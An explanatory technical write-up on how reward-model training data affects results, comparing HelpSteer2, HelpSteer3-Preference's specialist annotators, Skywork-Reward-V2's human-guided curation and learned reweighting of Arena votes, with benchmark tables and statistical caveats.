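### Ratings or choices

Wang and colleagues also suggest that HelpSteer2 succeeded because its raters gave more information about each response. HH-RLHF records only which of two responses a rater preferred, while HelpSteer2 records five scores for each response. A model can therefore learn that a response is long without learning that long responses are good.

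The main comparison casts doubt on the idea that graded ratings explain HelpSteer2's advantage. The first HelpSteer rated responses on the same five attributes, yet the reward model trained on it did worst. Open Assistant also has graded ratings, for quality, creativity and humor, and its reward model scored 10 points lower than HelpSteer2's.

The HelpSteer2-Preference paper tests the explanation directly, because the same raters scored and compared the same responses. After scoring the two responses, they chose the better one, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a reason. They could not declare a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid. After filtering, 7,118 pairs remained.

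Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a newer model with chatbot training. To use the strength of a preference, they multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss by m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

loss = −m × log P(preferred response beats the other)

If the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 for a slight preference and 0.94 for a strong one. If it scores that response 1 point lower, the losses are 1.31 and 3.94. Mistakes on strong preferences therefore influence training most.

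| Labels used for training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Choices without their strength | 91.5 |
| Choices weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted choices | 93.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices inferred from the ratings | 92.9 |

Ratings and choices weighted by strength of preference did about equally well. Ignoring preference strength lowered the score by 1.2 points, and adding the four other attributes didn't help. The form of the labels matters, but far too little to explain HelpSteer2's lead.

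NVIDIA's raters also produced data much more useful than HH-RLHF, even when the reward model saw only A-or-B choices. The model trained on those choices scored 91.5, but it started from a better language model than the HH-RLHF model did. For five-attribute ratings, the newer starting model came with a gain of 3.6 points, from 88.8 to 92.4. Subtracting that gain from 91.5 as a rough adjustment gives about 88, still 14 points above the HH-RLHF model.

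Direct choices contain some information that ratings lack. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The difference between direct choices and ratings was larger when Wang and colleagues trained policies directly with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a policy's responses with those of a reference model, the policy trained on direct choices scored 40.4%, compared with 32.6% for the one trained on choices inferred from ratings.

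Wang and colleagues also trained models to read both responses and generate a verdict. Models trained to write out the rater's full reason scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for models trained only to name the better response. Raters had little guidance on how to structure their reasons, so more structured explanations might work better.

### Settings chosen by the dataset's makers

NVIDIA's researchers tried five learning rates, which control how much a model changes at each step. They chose one for HelpSteer2 and used it on the other datasets too. In the later experiments, the best rate varied with the type of label and was three times as high for plain choices as for five-attribute ratings. Models trained on the older datasets might therefore have scored somewhat higher with learning rates chosen for those datasets.

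Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of training, using two passes through HelpSteer2 and the first HelpSteer but one through each of the other two datasets, to compensate roughly for the differences in size. This is one of several reasonable choices.

To combine the five predicted scores into one, the researchers searched for the weights that gave the best RewardBench results. For the 70-billion-parameter model, these were 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. This tuning probably raised HelpSteer2's score a little, but it can't account for much of the lead, since the later model that predicted only helpfulness needed no weights and did slightly better.

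In the later paper, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions of the model at each rate, and reported the best RewardBench score. If scores varied randomly by about half a point, the best of 12 versions would score about 0.8 points above a typical one. Sampling error on the 2,985 test items adds a margin of about one point. Differences of a few tenths of a point between label formats therefore mean little, and even the 1.4-point benefit of filtering is uncertain.

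RewardBench's maintainers found 42 HelpSteer2 prompts that shared a sequence of seven words with a benchmark prompt. Many of the overlaps came from common openings such as "I want you to act as a novelist". Removing the 42 prompts lowered the score only from 93.7 to 93.3.

Together, these choices could plausibly shift the results by a few points, but they are unlikely to reverse a lead of 10 points or more. Independent work also provides some support for the weak results of older data. Shen and colleagues found that reward models trained on HH-RLHF did little better than guessing on difficult chat, though they used a much smaller model and saw the same problem with UltraFeedback.

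HelpSteer2 also beat only the three other human-labeled datasets in the comparison, not every alternative available in 2024. NVIDIA chose datasets whose licenses allow commercial use, which excluded data from GPT-4. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with GPT-4 data, scored 90.8, 2 points above NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model.

### General raters, not experts

HelpSteer2 used roughly 1,000 crowd annotators, so its results don't support paying experts. NVIDIA adapted the task to what these annotators could judge by filtering out prompts with code and telling them to skip any remaining task that required writing or understanding more than trivial code.

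Raters still had to judge some technical matters. The top complexity score meant that an expert in the field could have written the response. Agreement on complexity stayed low, with a final kappa of 0.427. For correctness, raters could mark that they were unsure when they couldn't verify the main facts.

Correctness and helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 had a correlation of 0.94, so the helpfulness labels depend heavily on how well general raters could check facts. The raters agreed closely on correctness (0.793), but they could also have agreed because most of them missed the same technical error. No experts rated the same responses, so we can't tell from HelpSteer2 whether experts would have caught more such errors. NVIDIA first recruited specialists for its next dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference.

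Although these labels came from general raters who had seen almost no code, the model trained on them scored 90.7 on RewardBench's reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and programming. Perhaps this is because the starting model was already quite good at code.

### Results from 2024

On June 12, 2024, a 340-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 led RewardBench with a score of 92.0. By October 1, the leading score was 94.1, from a model trained on both the ratings and the direct choices. Wang and colleagues had raised the score from 93.7 to 94.1 by extrapolating from the ratings-only model through the one trained on both, after trying 29 values for how far to extrapolate.

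By 2025, the best reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench, and Wang and colleagues considered it no longer relevant for comparing them. They moved to harder benchmarks, where models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference did better than one trained on HelpSteer2's direct choices.

HelpSteer2 has also aged, since its responses come from models of 2024 and earlier. NVIDIA made it partly because older datasets become less useful as language models improve. A developer who trained a current model on it would face the problem that HH-RLHF had in NVIDIA's comparison, because accurate labels on old responses may be of little use for judging a stronger policy's responses.

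## HelpSteer3-Preference and its specialist annotators

HelpSteer2 relied on general raters. For HelpSteer3-Preference, its 2025 successor, NVIDIA recruited people with a relevant degree, software experience or fluency in a language to label three of the dataset's four parts. Wang and colleagues then trained the same language model on each part and on several combinations. The model trained on programmers' labels scored lowest of the four on a test of coding problems, while the one trained on labels for non-English conversations scored highest on an English benchmark. The instructions the raters received and the length of the responses they preferred probably explain these results better than their qualifications do, though the experiment can't completely separate these causes.

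### Four parts and their raters

HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 pairs of responses. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions labeled them.

| Part | Pairs | Requirement for raters | Vendor | Source of prompts | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No subject expertise | Scale AI | WildChat | 0.896 |
| STEM | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject | Scale AI | WildChat | 0.894 |
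| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | Scale AI | ShareGPT | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | Translated | ShareGPT | 0.857 |

STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. WildChat is a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations that runs to April 2024, a year later than ShareGPT. The Code part covers 14 programming languages, and 38% of it is in Python. The Multilingual part covers 13 languages other than English, and 30% of it is in Chinese. Seventeen language models wrote the responses, and the two responses to a prompt always came from different models.

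Raters chose among six options, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). As in HelpSteer2-Preference, they couldn't declare a tie. They explained each choice in 10 to 50 words, and could search the web but not use AI tools.

Three to five people judged each pair, and NVIDIA again kept only the three labels closest to each other and deleted the pairs with the widest disagreements. The published dataset includes pairs whose average label rounded to zero, but Wang and colleagues left them out of training, so each reward model learned from fewer pairs than the table lists. According to NVIDIA's dataset description, each pair comes with up to three individual labels and their reasons, so outside researchers can't work out how often raters agreed before the filtering.

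As in HelpSteer2-Preference, the kappa values come from the filtered data, which makes agreement look higher than it was. Wang and colleagues credit the high agreement partly to strict recruitment requirements. But the General raters, who didn't have to meet those requirements, agreed as closely as the scientists and programmers did.

Raters probably disagreed no more on the Multilingual part than on the General part, despite the lower weighted kappa. Weighted kappa measures disagreement relative to the spread of the ratings, and the Multilingual ratings were less spread out (a standard deviation of 1.70, against 2.04 for General). The kappas and standard deviations together imply that two raters typically differed by about 1 point in both parts.

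Wang and colleagues searched the raters' written reasons for indications of what they paid attention to, using keywords such as "accurate" and "wrong" for correctness, or "concise" and "detailed" for length. Correctness came up in 62% of the STEM reasons, 55% of the Code reasons and 49% of the General ones. Length came up most often in Code, at 38%, against 31% in General. Keyword counts miss many mentions, but these suggest that programmers considered length more often than general raters did.

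### One model trained on each part

Every reward model in the comparison started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Wang and colleagues trained them with the Bradley-Terry loss weighted by strength of preference, tried three learning rates and evaluated several saved versions of each model. They tested the models on two benchmarks designed to be harder than RewardBench.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,327 prompts: 129 for chat, 441 for safety, 529 for mathematics and 228 for code. Each prompt has a good and a bad answer, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Pairing each version of the good answer with each version of the bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The good answer is longer or more heavily formatted in the three "Easy" comparisons, the bad answer is in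 the three "Hard" ones, and both have the same style in the remaining three. The overall score is the average of the scores in the four subject areas.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, both written by OpenAI's GPT-4o for the same difficult question. Because one model wrote both, their style is little help in telling which is correct. The benchmark has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

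| Training data | Pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | JudgeBench coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 18,638 | 77.1 | 69.7 | 59.5 |
| STEM only | 4,918 | 78.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| Code only | 8,857 | 73.5 | 72.0 | 54.8 |
| Multilingual only | 8,063 | 82.4 | 69.4 | 59.5 |
| General, STEM and Code | 32,413 | 79.9 | 73.7 | 66.7 |
| All four parts | 40,476 | 78.5 | 68.9 | 71.4 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3 | 68.6 | 54.8 |
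| INF-ORM | about 77,000 | 76.3 | 66.9 | 52.4 |
| Skywork | about 77,000 | 73.6 | 64.9 | 57.1 |

The number of pairs predicted the scores poorly. The smallest dataset in the table scored higher than the two largest on both benchmarks, and the General part scored no higher on RM-Bench than HelpSteer2-Preference, which is half its size.

### Why programmers' labels did badly on coding

The model trained only on the Code part chose the correct program in 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding pairs, the lowest score among the models trained on each of the four parts. It did no better than the model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, whose raters lacked programming expertise and saw almost no code.

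Wang and colleagues think their guidelines explain this. They had asked the programmers to consider whether the code was correct, had enough comments and followed an established style. Comments and style matter to someone who maintains the code, but they don't count on either benchmark. JudgeBench takes its coding problems from programming contests, and the RM-Bench team checked each program with automatic tests.

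The coding score alone is weak evidence for this explanation. With only 42 pairs, 54.8% means 23 correct choices, compared with 25 for the General and Multilingual models and 28 for the STEM model, and the margin of error is about 15 points. On RM-Bench's larger set of coding problems, the Code model scored 65.5, above the General model (63.1) but below the Multilingual (66.8) and STEM (68.5) models.

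RM-Bench's style comparisons are much stronger evidence. Across all subjects, the Code model was right in 94.0% of Easy comparisons, the highest score of any model in the paper, but in only 52.2% of Hard ones, the lowest score among the models trained on the four parts. It had learned to favor longer and more heavily formatted answers so strongly that it did little better than guessing when the bad answer had that style. In the Code part, the response raters preferred was on average 19.4% longer than the other.

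The guidelines can't fully explain the preference for length, because they ranked correctness above clarity and length and told raters to lean slightly toward the shorter response when two seemed equally good. The responses themselves may have contributed. The two responses to a prompt came from different models, and if the more capable model usually wrote more, even raters who cared only about correctness would have preferred the longer response most of the time. A reward model trained on those labels would learn to use length as a sign of quality. Length is a much less useful sign on the benchmarks' coding problems, where GPT-4o wrote both programs.

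The starting model also affects coding scores, perhaps more than the labels do. Wang and colleagues trained generative reward models, which write an analysis of the responses before scoring them, on all four parts of the dataset. One that started from a model trained for reasoning chose the right program in 76.2% of JudgeBench's coding pairs, compared with 45.2% for one that started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and used the same labels. Recognizing a subtle bug probably requires an ability that a model can't learn from a few thousand preference labels.

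The programmers' labels weren't generally worse either. The Code model had the highest JudgeBench score of the four single-part models, mainly because it got 74.0% of the knowledge pairs right while the others got between 63.0% and 66.2%. The paper doesn't explain this gap of at least 12 of the 154 knowledge pairs, which is larger than the gap in coding.

Expertise improves a label only to the extent that the question draws on it. NVIDIA asked programmers which response was better overall, including how readable the code was. Programming experience helps raters answer that question well, but a reward model trained on accurate answers won't necessarily learn to identify which program passes its tests. In its guidelines, NVIDIA also asked raters to score each response's correctness separately. Training a reward model on those scores would be a fairer test of the programmers' knowledge, though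 it might still fall short because the guidelines allow web searches but include no instruction to run the code. Wang and colleagues suggest combining the Code part with datasets that focus on correct code.

### Why the Multilingual part resisted long answers

The Multilingual model's lead on RM-Bench came from the Hard comparisons. On the Easy ones, it did worse than the models trained on the other parts.

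| Part | How much longer the preferred response was | Easy | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 3.6% | 86.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| General | 8.7% | 90.4 | 67.5 | 22.9 |
| STEM | 10.6% | 90.6 | 70.1 | 20.5 |
| Code | 19.4% | 94.0 | 52.2 | 41.8 |

In the Code part, length was a useful clue to which response the raters preferred. In the Multilingual part, preferred responses were barely longer than rejected ones, so favoring length would have done little to help the model predict the raters' preferences.

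A comparison with the model trained on the three English parts supports this account. When both answers were concise, the two models picked the right one about equally often (84.7% for the Multilingual model and 84.6% for the English one). When the wrong answer was long and the right one was concise, the Multilingual model's accuracy fell to 78.3% and the English model's to 59.8%. This suggests that the Multilingual model was less misled by length but no better at recognizing a good answer.

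The same explanation doesn't work as well for formatting. Preferred responses in the Multilingual part had 3.6 times as many headings as rejected ones and 77% more bold text, larger differences than in any other part. Yet adding Markdown to a long wrong answer lowered the Multilingual model's accuracy by only 4.0 points, compared with 7.5 for the English model. Headings may have had a limited effect because they were rare, averaging about one for every three preferred responses.

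Wang and colleagues don't say why length mattered less to the Multilingual raters. These raters worked for a different vendor and more often called a response only "slightly better". Their prompts came from the older ShareGPT collection and may have been simpler, in which case a longer answer would less often be more useful. NVIDIA also told them to penalize responses in the wrong language. An English reply to a Chinese question usually takes more characters than a Chinese reply with the same content, so some longer responses would have lost because of their language rather than their length.

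The annotators' fluency probably doesn't explain the Multilingual model's high score, because RM-Bench's prompts are in English and skill in judging Korean or Polish gives no direct advantage. The benchmark's design also magnified the lead. About four fifths of the gap between the Multilingual model and the one trained on all four parts came from the chat category, which has only 129 prompts but counts for a quarter of the score. Chat answers also vary most in length, with detailed ones roughly nine times as long as concise ones.

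A preference for longer answers is not always a mistake, because someone new to a subject may want the extra explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that many of the General raters were in this position, since NVIDIA had not selected them for expertise. But the STEM and Code raters were specialists, and the difference in length between the responses they preferred and those they rejected was even larger.

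### Why adding data lowered the score

The reward model trained on all four parts scored 78.5 on RM-Bench, 3.9 points below the model trained on the Multilingual part alone, despite having five times as much data. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the parts in preferred response length. Four fifths of the full dataset comes from the English parts, where longer responses won more often, and a reward model that gives each response a single score must apply one standard to all of them. The combined model scored 71.9 on the Hard comparisons, close to the English model's 71.1 and far below the Multilingual model's 80.0.

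More data helped when the parts were similar. The model trained on the General, STEM and Code parts together scored higher on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench than the models trained on each part separately. Adding the Multilingual part lowered its RM-Bench score from 79.9 to 78.5 and its JudgeBench score from 73.7 (258 correct pairs) to 68.9 (241).

The effect of length doesn't explain this second drop well, because adding the Multilingual part should have made the English model more resistant to long answers. The combined model did slightly better on Hard comparisons but lost accuracy in mathematics, code and chat. Some of the drop may be chance, and some may come from mixing raters who used the scale differently.

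Wang and colleagues left out one part of the full dataset at a time and found that a part's score when used alone also didn't predict how much it added to the others.

| Part left out | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| General | 77.2 | 70.3 |
| STEM | 77.1 | 70.3 |
| Code | 76.6 | 70.9 |
| Multilingual | 79.9 | 73.7 |

Training on the Code part alone gave the lowest score on RM-Bench, yet removing Code from the full dataset lowered the score most. Removal raised the score only for the Multilingual part, which had scored highest alone. The separate scores were therefore a poor guide to which part to discard. On JudgeBench, removing any part raised the score, though differences of 1 or 2 points there amount to only five to seven pairs.

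How well the parts combine depends on how a model learns from the labels. The generative reward models that started from the reasoning model scored 75.1 on JudgeBench after training on all four parts, compared with 73.4 for the English parts and 72.3 for the Multilingual part. Wang and colleagues conclude that writing an analysis before judging lets a model adapt its standard to the kind of task. But on RM-Bench, the Multilingual part alone still did best, with 84.2 against 82.7. These models also need more than 100 times as much computation for each judgment.

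### Older and larger datasets on the same starting model

Wang and colleagues claim an improvement of about 10 points over the best earlier reward models on each benchmark. Part of the gain comes from training rather than data. NVIDIA's previous reward model, built on Llama 3.1 with HelpSteer2 data, scored 70.7 on RM-Bench. Retraining on HelpSteer2-Preference with Llama 3.3 and the new settings raised the score to 77.3 without any new labels.

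The full HelpSteer3-Preference dataset looks much less impressive when compared with that retrained model. It has more than four times as many pairs and used thousands of specialist raters, but the model trained on it scored 1.2 points higher on RM-Bench and got one more pair right on JudgeBench. The larger gains, about 5 points on each benchmark, came from choosing the best combination of the dataset's parts for each benchmark after seeing the results.

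The two mixed public datasets did worse despite being much larger. For *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled 81,973 pairs from existing collections and later removed about 5,000 whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench. People labeled only about a sixth of the original set. Another reward model, ArmoRM, labeled most of the rest, and GPT-4 labeled about a tenth. The collection includes 7,221 pairs from HelpSteer2, so the Skywork model was trained on much of the same data as the HelpSteer2-Preference model, plus some 70,000 other pairs. It still scored 3.7 points lower on RM-Bench.

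Skywork's extra pairs may have added little, because the best version of the model trained on them came after 200 steps, when training had covered at most about a third of the dataset. In almost all comparisons between these datasets, the prompts, responses and labelers all differ, so the comparisons can't show that human labels caused the difference.

Comparing Skywork with INF-ORM is more informative, because INF-ORM uses the same pairs. Yang, Qu and Tan (2024), in *INF Outcome Reward Model*, had GPT-4o, rather than human experts, rate how much better each preferred response was on a scale from 1 to 3. With these ratings, the score rose from 73.6 to 76.3 on RM-Bench and from 64.9 to 66.9 on JudgeBench. INF-ORM also trained for twice as many steps, but the result agrees with NVIDIA's earlier finding that labels are more useful when they record the strength of a preference.

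Whether a dataset counts as small also depends on what it is compared with. Liu and colleagues presented Skywork as proof that "small but high-quality datasets yield the best reward models", because a 27-billion-parameter model scored 93.8 on RewardBench when trained on it, against 88.1 with a mixture of 700,000 pairs. In NVIDIA's comparison, Skywork is one of the two largest datasets, and it ranked near the bottom.

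### What changed along with the raters

NVIDIA's experiment can't isolate the value of specialist raters, because no general raters labeled the STEM or Code items. Each part of the dataset has its own prompts and raters. The Code and Multilingual raters also had extra instructions, and the Multilingual raters came through a different vendor. Readers therefore can't tell whether the Code part's poor results come from the programmers who rated it or from the programming prompts.

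Comparing the General and STEM parts comes closest to testing the effect of rater expertise. Both used WildChat prompts, raters from Scale AI and the same basic guidelines, and a similar share of their raters lived in the United States (57% for General and 59% for STEM). The two parts differ mainly in subject, size and whether raters needed a degree.

The STEM model scored 1.3 points higher than the General model on RM-Bench and was trained on about a quarter as many pairs. But that difference could be due to chance, and the General model got three more pairs right on JudgeBench, so these results don't establish that one expert label is worth several ordinary ones. The STEM model also had no advantage in mathematics, where a science degree should help most. It scored 79.9 on RM-Bench mathematics, compared with 79.8 for the General model, and got 42 of the 56 JudgeBench mathematics pairs right,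 compared with 46.

The comparison also lacks a model trained on only 4,918 General pairs. HelpSteer2-Preference reached 77.3 with half as many pairs as the General part, which suggests that a smaller General set might have done nearly as well as the full one. If so, the STEM part's small size would be little evidence about the effect of expertise.

NVIDIA could have measured the effect of the degree requirement by having its General raters label the same STEM pairs and training a second model on their labels. Other researchers have had experts and non-experts label the same items, but most did not train reward models on the results.

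## Large datasets cleaned or reweighted with a small trusted set

Developers can use a small set of careful labels to decide which labels in a large, doubtful set to keep, correct or count more heavily. One research team did this with 40 million public preference pairs, and another with 155,577 votes by users of the chatbot comparison site Arena. Both got better results than they did by training on the large dataset unchanged. But the first team probably had around 100,000 careful labels, and the second team's "Expert" set consists of ordinary users' votes.

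### How Skywork sorted 40 million pairs

Skywork AI made the mixed dataset of about 77,000 pairs that ranked near the bottom in NVIDIA's comparison. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*) describes the company's next reward models. The team started from that dataset, which it calls the seed, and gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts or responses in more than 99% of the pairs. The team generated no new responses, so its task was to decide whether each pair's existing label was right.

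The first stage covered up to a million pairs in eight rounds. Each round had five steps:

1. Language models describe each pair: the type of task, whether it has an objective answer, how controversial the choice is, what a user would want, and how to judge this particular pair.
2. People check some of the pairs, correct the descriptions and choose the better response. These are the gold labels. Annotators must use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They may consult language models on other questions, but they make the final decision, and they discard pairs they can't decide.
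3. The team trains a reward model on labels from language models (the silver labels) and tests it on the gold ones.
4. The reward model's mistakes determine which pairs come next. If it gave the right response in a gold pair a probability p of 0.5 or less, the team takes the eight most similar pairs from the pool. Otherwise it takes 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A gold pair that the model got right with 60% confidence brings in four new pairs, and one at 95% brings in one.
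5. Several language models judge each new pair several times, with up to eight similar gold pairs in view as examples, and the team combines their verdicts into a silver label.

The second stage filtered the remaining pairs automatically, using two reward models, the best one from the first stage and another trained only on gold labels. A pair kept its original label only if the label matched the preference of the gold reward model and that of either the other reward model or the language-model judges. After both stages, 26 million of the 40 million pairs remained.

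Liu and colleagues report that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. Their annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which suggests a total of roughly 100,000. That is about 0.25% of the 40 million pairs, but about ten times the size of HelpSteer2.

### Uncurated and curated pairs

To separate the effects of data quantity and quality, the team tracked reward models through the eight rounds on an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks. "Flipped" means the team also reversed the labels of rejected pairs and added them back.

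| Round | No filtering | Filtered without human guidance | Filtered with gold labels | Filtered with gold labels, plus flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Eight rounds of filtered data raised the score by 8.0 points, compared with 2.2 points for eight rounds of unfiltered data. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs in the second stage produced a model no better than the seed model, but with filtering, this stage brought the largest gains.

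Random errors can't explain why the 12 million pairs added nothing. Even if 30% of their labels were flipped at random, they would be as informative as about 1.9 million accurate labels by the earlier calculation, many times the size of the seed set. Probably either the labels had systematic errors or the pairs contained little new information. None of the 12 million had human labels, because the team had used all the human-labeled pairs in the first stage. The result is evidence against adding AI-labeled pairs in bulk, but it is little help in judging cheap human labels.

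In another test, a reward model with 8 billion parameters outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion, after training on 1.8% of the 16 million curated pairs. Liu and colleagues describe this as quality mattering more than volume. But 1.8% is about 290,000 pairs, more than HH-RLHF contains. As with *LIMO*, producing the small dataset took a much larger effort, which here required the gold labels, the language-model judges and both reward models.

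People also checked samples of the second stage's decisions and agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and 92% of those they flipped. When two of Skywork's older reward models made the decisions together, the figures were 71% and 60%. By the rule from the filtering experiments, if 86% of kept labels are right, flipped labels are worth adding when more than about 68% of them are right. The new models' flips were well above that threshold. The older models' kept labels were less accurate, so by the same rule, adding their flips would have neither helped nor hurt much.

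### What the human labels contributed

The table's column without human guidance comes from repeating the eight rounds without showing the language models any gold examples. The final score was 4.8 points lower than with gold labels. Adding flipped labels barely raised the score (74.5), but raised it by 4 points when people had guided the process. The true gap may be larger, because the reward models used for filtering in this test came from the human-guided pipeline.

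The annotators who made the gold labels had a lot of help, which seems to have mattered as much as the annotators themselves. In a smaller experiment, the same annotators curated three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0.

| What the annotators had | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
| The written descriptions as well | 1.1 |
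| Search engines and language models as well | 3.2 |

Beforehand, reward models trained on the three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the unaided annotators' gain could be due to chance. In a related test, language models working without human examples added only 0.1, while showing them similar gold pairs added 0.9.

Agreement with the gold labels follows the same order. On questions with objective answers, language models alone agreed with the gold label 75% of the time, people without AI tools 81%, and the two together 87%. When the language models also saw similar gold pairs, agreement reached 93%. On subjective questions, the corresponding figures were 63%, 76%, 77% and 84%. The comparison is biased toward the combined methods, however, because people and language models made the gold labels together.

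Skywork's result doesn't depend on specialist annotators. Fewer than 20 people did the labeling, including some of the paper's authors. Liu and colleagues found language models more reliable than these annotators on mathematics and code, and considered language models with tools the only practical alternative to hiring experts for pairs that required knowledge the annotators lacked. They did not have experts label the same pairs, so it is unknown how much experts would have helped. They suggest that about 100,000 gold labels are enough but did not compare gold sets of different sizes.

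### An 8B model against earlier 70B ones

The final 8-billion-parameter reward model, built on Llama 3.1, beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks tested, including RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 model, 70B | 76.7 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 71.6 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
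| Skywork V2 on Qwen3, 1.7B | 68.3 | 78.7 | 72.9 | 75.2 |
| Skywork V2 on Qwen3, 8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Skywork V2 on Llama 3.1, 8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.8 |

Data can make up for a large difference in model size, but the starting model still matters a great deal. Llama 3.1 scored 6.5 points higher than a Qwen3 model of the same size when both were trained on the same 26 million pairs.

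*Patterning in Practice* (2026) includes a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B with only the seed dataset, which allows a comparison with the starting model held fixed. The seed-only model scored 66.9 on RM-Bench, while Liu and colleagues got 86.1 by training the same Gemma model on their curated data. On the Hard comparisons, the seed-only model was right 42.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while Skywork's new Llama model was right 86.5% of the time. More data and better labels could both have contributed to the improvement, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

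Better AI labelers probably explain part of the lead over the 70B models. Skywork's judges included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and other language models that didn't exist when INF-ORM came out in 2024. When the team had all its judges vote on the benchmark pairs, the combined vote averaged 86.0, almost exactly the 8B reward model's score.

The annotators gave priority to pairs with objective answers and little controversy, which makes the curated pairs resemble benchmark pairs. Liu and colleagues suspect that this resemblance partly explains the benchmark results. They also warn that their fixed guidelines may miss minority preferences. A benchmark with one right answer per pair wouldn't reveal this.

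The team also trained a reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. The best of these models averaged 69.4, and a model trained on all the datasets combined averaged 68.9. HelpSteer3-Preference scored 68.2, a mixture of 700,000 pairs scored 68.7, and HelpSteer2, the small curated dataset, scored 63.6, about 5 points below the large mixture. HelpSteer2's score may understate its quality because the model trained too briefly. At the team's usual settings, one pass in batches of 256 pairs, it would have trained for at most about 40 steps.

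Skywork's 8B model still led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard in March 2026, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026). In June, *Skill-RM* (2026) reported an average of 86.2 on three benchmarks for a judge built on a 27B model, compared with 85.6 for Skywork's model.

### Giving each vote its own weight

Filtering makes an all-or-nothing decision about each label. In October 2026, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, instead let each label count by a different amount. They multiply the usual Bradley-Terry loss ℓ on each pair by a weight w and add up the results:

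weighted loss = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ

A weight of 1 leaves a preference pair's influence on training unchanged, 0 removes the pair, and 2 has the same effect as including it twice. Weights can't be negative, so the method can ignore a wrong label but can't reverse it.

To find the weights, the method sets them all to 1, trains a reward model and measures its loss on a small trusted set, called the target. It then calculates whether giving each training pair slightly more weight would have raised or lowered that loss. Pairs that would have lowered it gain weight, and the others lose weight. The process repeats over several training runs. Each calculation follows a pair's effect through a long stretch of training, typically 5% to 10% of a run, because looking at single steps works much worse.

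Reweighting votes can correct some errors that raters share. In the earlier example, biased raters chose the cautious answer 38% of the time instead of 62%. Giving votes for cautious answers 2.7 times as much weight as other votes restores the 62%. Without a trusted set, there is no way to tell that the votes need this correction.

Driss and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified linear model in which half of the training labels contain a small error tied to an irrelevant feature. Training on all the labels and then fine-tuning on the trusted set leaves some error, however large the training set. Using the trusted set instead to pick the best subset of the training data shrinks the error toward zero. The proof assumes a perfect search over subsets, which the real method only approximates. It also requires enough clean labels, so reweighting could not help if every rater had always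 chosen the copied summary.

### Arena votes and a STEM target

The team trained on 155,577 votes by Arena users, after removing ties and longer conversations. The main reward model was small, with 0.5 billion parameters. The STEM target combined pairs from the STEM and Code parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, labeled by NVIDIA's specialist annotators, with pairs of mathematical solutions chosen for correctness. The team used 6,796 pairs to learn the weights and another 6,796 to test the result.

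Learned weights cut the loss on the STEM test pairs by 15%. In a separate run, they cut it from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that always gives both responses a 50% chance has a loss of 0.693, so the reward model had learned almost nothing about these pairs from the unweighted votes. The weights raised the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the right response from about 52% to 57%.

This is a real gain, but the resulting model is still weak at judging STEM answers. The team reports losses rather than accuracies, so some of the gain may come from better calibration rather than better ranking.

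Weighting did better than selection. Driss and colleagues tried three methods that score each vote's usefulness and discard the lowest-scoring votes. The best, TRAK, reached a loss of 0.619 when it kept 90% of the votes, compared with 0.578 for weighting. When TRAK kept only the top 10%, the loss rose to 1.023, much worse than guessing. Another method, TracIn, did even worse when it kept 10%. Users had preferred the shorter response in 81% of the votes TracIn kept, compared with 40% in the full set, so the reward model may have learned to favor short answers.

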